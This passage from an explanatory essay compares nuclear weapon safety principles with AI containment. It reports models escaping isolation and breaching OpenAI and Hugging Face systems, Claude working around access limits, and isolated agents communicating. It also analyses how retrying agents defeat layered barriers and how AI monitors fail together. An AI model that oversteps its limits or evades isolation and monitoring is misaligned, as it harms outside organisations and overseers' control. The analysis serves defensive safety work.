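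Another reply suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as 99.99 per cent success at resisting certain attacks. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. He accepts that language models could become that reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but doubts that they would stay reliable in strange situations. Weapon engineers also face conditions that differ from their tests, and they deal with this by letting an accident make the weapon inoperable. This works only because an inoperable weapon is safe. An AI could also stop in unfamiliar situations, but something would first have to recognise that the situation was unfamiliar.

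### The six conditions applied to a general model

How well a general AI model meets the conditions depends partly on where it runs. The table compares a model in a closed research cluster with the same model after release, when many people use it and it has internet access.

| Condition | In a closed research cluster | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic function can be named | Partly: reaching outside systems is one | No: the possible harms are too varied |
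| Few paths lead to it | Possibly, if the cluster has few connections | No |
| Passive safe state | Yes, for the model itself | Partly: people may depend on it |
| Intended use is rare and distinct | Yes, for moving data out | No |
| Parts fail predictably | Not the model | Not the model |
| Safeguards can be independent | Partly | Partly |

**Naming the danger** is easiest while the AI is still in the cluster, where engineers can treat any contact with the outside world as the event to prevent. After release, the product is meant to have such contact, and the dangerous event might be a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or something nobody has listed.

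Releasing a model also adds paths between it and the outside world. Even a closed cluster needs ways to bring in software and take out results, but engineers can count them. A released model can act through every website, program and person it communicates with.

**A passive safe state** is the condition that AI meets best. A model that is not running does nothing, and unlike a reactor, it produces no heat after shutdown. But stopping it does not undo its earlier actions, such as starting a program on another machine. If a hospital relies on a model for urgent decisions, switching it off may harm patients.

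**Distinct use** is a problem because harmful actions can look like ordinary work. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic described unintended actions that its model Claude had taken on real websites and systems, including submitting a sensitive form and getting around access limits. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. No special signal separated these cases from the thousands of similar tasks that went well.

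An AI model does not **fail predictably**, because it has no equivalent of a melting point. The servers, switches and cables around it fail more predictably.

**Independence** is achievable between different kinds of safeguards, such as a disconnected cable and a human reviewer, but much harder to achieve between safeguards that are AI models.

OpenAI's approach changes with these conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it cannot yet count on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Once staff use a model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code,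 and OpenAI depends more on alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests and on monitoring. OpenAI therefore relies most on physical barriers, which most resemble the 3I principles, before the product is useful to customers.

### Fires do not search for gaps

A fire gets through a weak point in a barrier only if it happens to reach it. Capable AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row, can respond to a blocked route by trying another. This is the most important difference between a weapon accident and an AI system that goes wrong.

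The unique signal shows how much weapon safety depends on accidents being undirected. Its pattern is usually not secret, so an agent that could read the engineering documents and reach the input could send it. Stopping a capable agent requires a barrier with secret keys that the agent cannot reach, like the coded locks of use control.

Successive barriers also give less protection against an agent that can retry than against an accident. Suppose that each of two barriers has a gap, and that a random attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. An accident that gets a single try at both has a one in a million chance of getting through, because the probabilities multiply. An agent that can keep trying, and that keeps its position after passing the outer barrier, needs about 1,000 attempts at each, or 2,000 in all. An agent that learned from its failures would probably need fewer.

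The agent's chances depend heavily on what happens after a failed attempt:

| Response to each failed attempt | Agent's chance of passing both barriers |
|---|---|
| None | Certain, given enough time |
| 1 per cent chance of a permanent stop | About 1 in 120 |
| 10 per cent chance of a permanent stop | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Certain permanent stop | 1 in 1 million |

A permanent stop after the first failure restores the original figure. A strong link locks mechanically after a failed attempt, but for an AI agent, something has to recognise the failed attempt among millions of ordinary actions. The first failure also has to stop every copy, because if 10,000 copies each get one independent try, the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 1 per cent.

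OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a 2026 incident in which the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. The incident shows that the isolation was inadequate for the models inside it, but not how a released product would behave, because the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the tests could measure their full abilities.

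OpenAI then strengthened its barriers with sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs), network isolation and continuous security testing, as *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August (Maundrill, 2026). The barrier failed again within about a month of these improvements. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training, though monitoring caught it.

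Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. This was more like an equipment fault than a search for gaps or an escape. Here too, engineers have to check that a barrier exists before they rely on it.

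An agent can also get around a barrier without a hostile aim. According to the PyTorchKR summary, most of the actions Anthropic reported in October fell under what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task within its limits and worked around a limit instead of stopping. Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of these cases, but it expected ambiguous tasks to remain common in real use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effect on the outside world as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

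Leveson argues that safety and security are both about preventing losses, so she would not draw such a sharp line between accidents and adversaries. In her view, the same analysis can cover an operator who sends a launch command by mistake and one whom an intruder has tricked into sending it. Designers should assume that an enemy will get inside the system, and should make sure the enemy can do no harm from there. This is good advice for AI, and disconnecting the robot's pump applies it. Accidents and adversaries still require different tests. Engineers can burn and crush a barrier to learn how it responds to accidents, but they can learn whether a capable agent would find a way around it only by searching hard for one.

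OpenAI now conducts such searches by having teams of its strongest models repeatedly test the isolation. These teams can find many gaps before a model in training does. But even if they find none, the next model might, because it may be more capable. This is another form of Byrnes's problem with the indoor track.

### What works without detection

OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, with four layers: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring and response. Few measures in these layers are passive in the sense that weapon engineers use the word.

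| Measure | Needs detection or a decision at the time? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected power to a machine | No | Protects only that machine |
| No internet connection during training | No, if the connection is physically absent | Somebody may leave or create a connection |
| Sandboxes and virtual machines | No separate alarm, but the software has to work | Flaws in the software |
| Alignment training | No | Nobody can fully predict the behaviour |
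| Classifiers that block requests or actions | Yes | They can misjudge |
| Monitoring and a halt command | Yes | They can miss an event or respond too late |

Removing the internet connection is the closest equivalent to a weapon's exclusion region. Leveson names physical separation from other networks as one of the few highly successful security measures. But blocking a connection through network settings is less dependable than having no cable, because software enforces the settings. OpenAI uses three nested boundaries: the sandbox around the model, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a barrier between the whole cluster and the internet. After the September incident, it also added blocks in two layers that it describes as independent of each other.

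OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to include a stop function in their programs. It is partly passive because it also stops output if Control Room itself goes down, much as a furnace valve springs shut when the power fails.

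For any other problem, somebody or something has to notice it and decide to act. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the September incident, the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. A 35-second halt is very short compared with that delay, so the larger gain has to come from faster detection and decisions. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

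Even a response within 15 minutes may be slow for an AI system. An agent taking one action a second could take 900 actions in that time, and 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI has used together on a mathematical problem, could take nine million.

Monitoring a model's reasoning also works as a safeguard only while that reasoning remains visible and informative. For example, OpenAI notes that a model that writes out its intention to cheat while it reasons is easier to monitor than one that does not.

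In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Under the draft, a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules, which sounds much like inoperability. This would be a valuable habit, and it is the opposite of the persistence that Anthropic reported. But a model would fail safely only if training had produced the right disposition and the disposition held in a new situation, whereas a capacitor fails in a fire because its insulation melts. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

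Developers have one advantage over weapon engineers. A model can attempt the same kind of task millions of times, so developers may be able to run the roughly three million failure-free trials that a one-in-a-million claim requires. The result would apply only to tasks like those tested. It would provide little evidence about rare situations that the testers had not imagined, where a weak link is supposed to help.

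### Copied weights and shared models

Of the nuclear safety principles, inoperability transfers least well to AI. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Deleting one copy of the weights leaves every other copy working. A developer needs several copies to serve customers and recover from faults, and it cannot recall weights that someone has stolen or that it has released for download.

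Developers also want their safeguards to be reversible. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the incident. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes how the company resumed training after tightening security. A temporary stop gives people time to find a fault but leaves the model as capable as before, so it is more like a ready/safe switch set to "safe" than a weak link that has failed.

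A closer substitute for a weak link is to let the model's access expire. If an agent's permission to use a system ends after an hour unless a person renews it, the agent loses access even if nobody has detected a problem. The model's weights remain intact, but the model can do less. Designers can also build a physical weak link into a robot, such as a part that breaks before the arm can exert a dangerous force.

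Using identical copies as safeguards for each other creates a different problem, because copies with the same weights, given the same information, are likely to make the same mistake. A reply to Byrnes suggests that a data centre full of AI systems could tolerate a few bad ones, much as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Suppose a model makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 times and three copies vote. If they err independently, at least two will be wrong only about three times in a million. But because the copies are likely to err together, the true figure may be much closer to one in 1,000. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 student programs failed together more often than independent errors would predict, even though different people had written them.

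Copies can also influence one another. In OpenAI's July incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated. This removed any independence the designers had counted on and let the agents combine what each had found.

The same difficulty affects AI models that monitor other models. According to Maundrill, OpenAI's classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records of Claude's activity, which an earlier filter had selected from about 481 million. No group of people could have read that many records carefully. The review rediscovered the four known incidents and found no others as serious. This is useful evidence, but an action that looks harmless to Claude during a task may also look harmless to it during the review.

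Anthropic's first search had a simpler fault. It covered about 141,000 records but missed a set that also had internet access and contained one of the four incidents. A different reviewing model would not have found that incident, because the search had left out those records.

As with strong links, the best remedy is to use different kinds of safeguards. A model from another company may have different weaknesses, though similar training data could give it some of the same ones. A human reviewer is slower but may notice things a model misses. Physically disconnecting a system from the network doesn't rely on any model's judgement, so combining it with an AI monitor adds more protection than a second copy of the monitor would.

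### Who has to show that a model is safe

AI developers can draw some lessons from the history of weapon safety that do not depend on hardware. Governments accepted expensive and inconvenient safeguards, such as coded locks and the two-person rule, even though each could delay a launch. Progress also depended on people who wrote down their warnings and, like Bob Peurifoy, could refuse to approve a new weapon.

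OpenAI has created a similar point of control by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Review belongs at these points because it is harder to recall a model than to hold it back, and downloadable weights cannot be recalled. The company says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. Its safety advisers may examine these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. After the July incident, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. Sandia's experience suggests that outside investigators are particularly useful when they do not share the developers' assumptions.

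OpenAI also believes that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (advanced training by trial and reward). This puts the burden of proof on those who consider the system safe, as the Drell panel wanted for weapons. The safety argument for a warhead rests on the known properties of a few parts, but the documentation for AI cannot yet do so and has to rely much more on tests, monitoring records and the judgement of reviewers.

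AI developers can at least respond to a problem more quickly. The SRAM-A missile stayed on alert for more than 15 years after Sandia's formal warning, while OpenAI paused its most capable models on the day of the September incident. But pausing a training run is easier than weakening a nuclear deterrent, and the pause lasted only 11 days. A longer delay would be a harder test. In a reply to Byrnes, an engineer of large computer systems warns that beyond about 99.9 per cent reliability, each further improvement takes far more money and sacrifices far more features and speed. The engineer expects competition to prevent any serious slowdown for safety.
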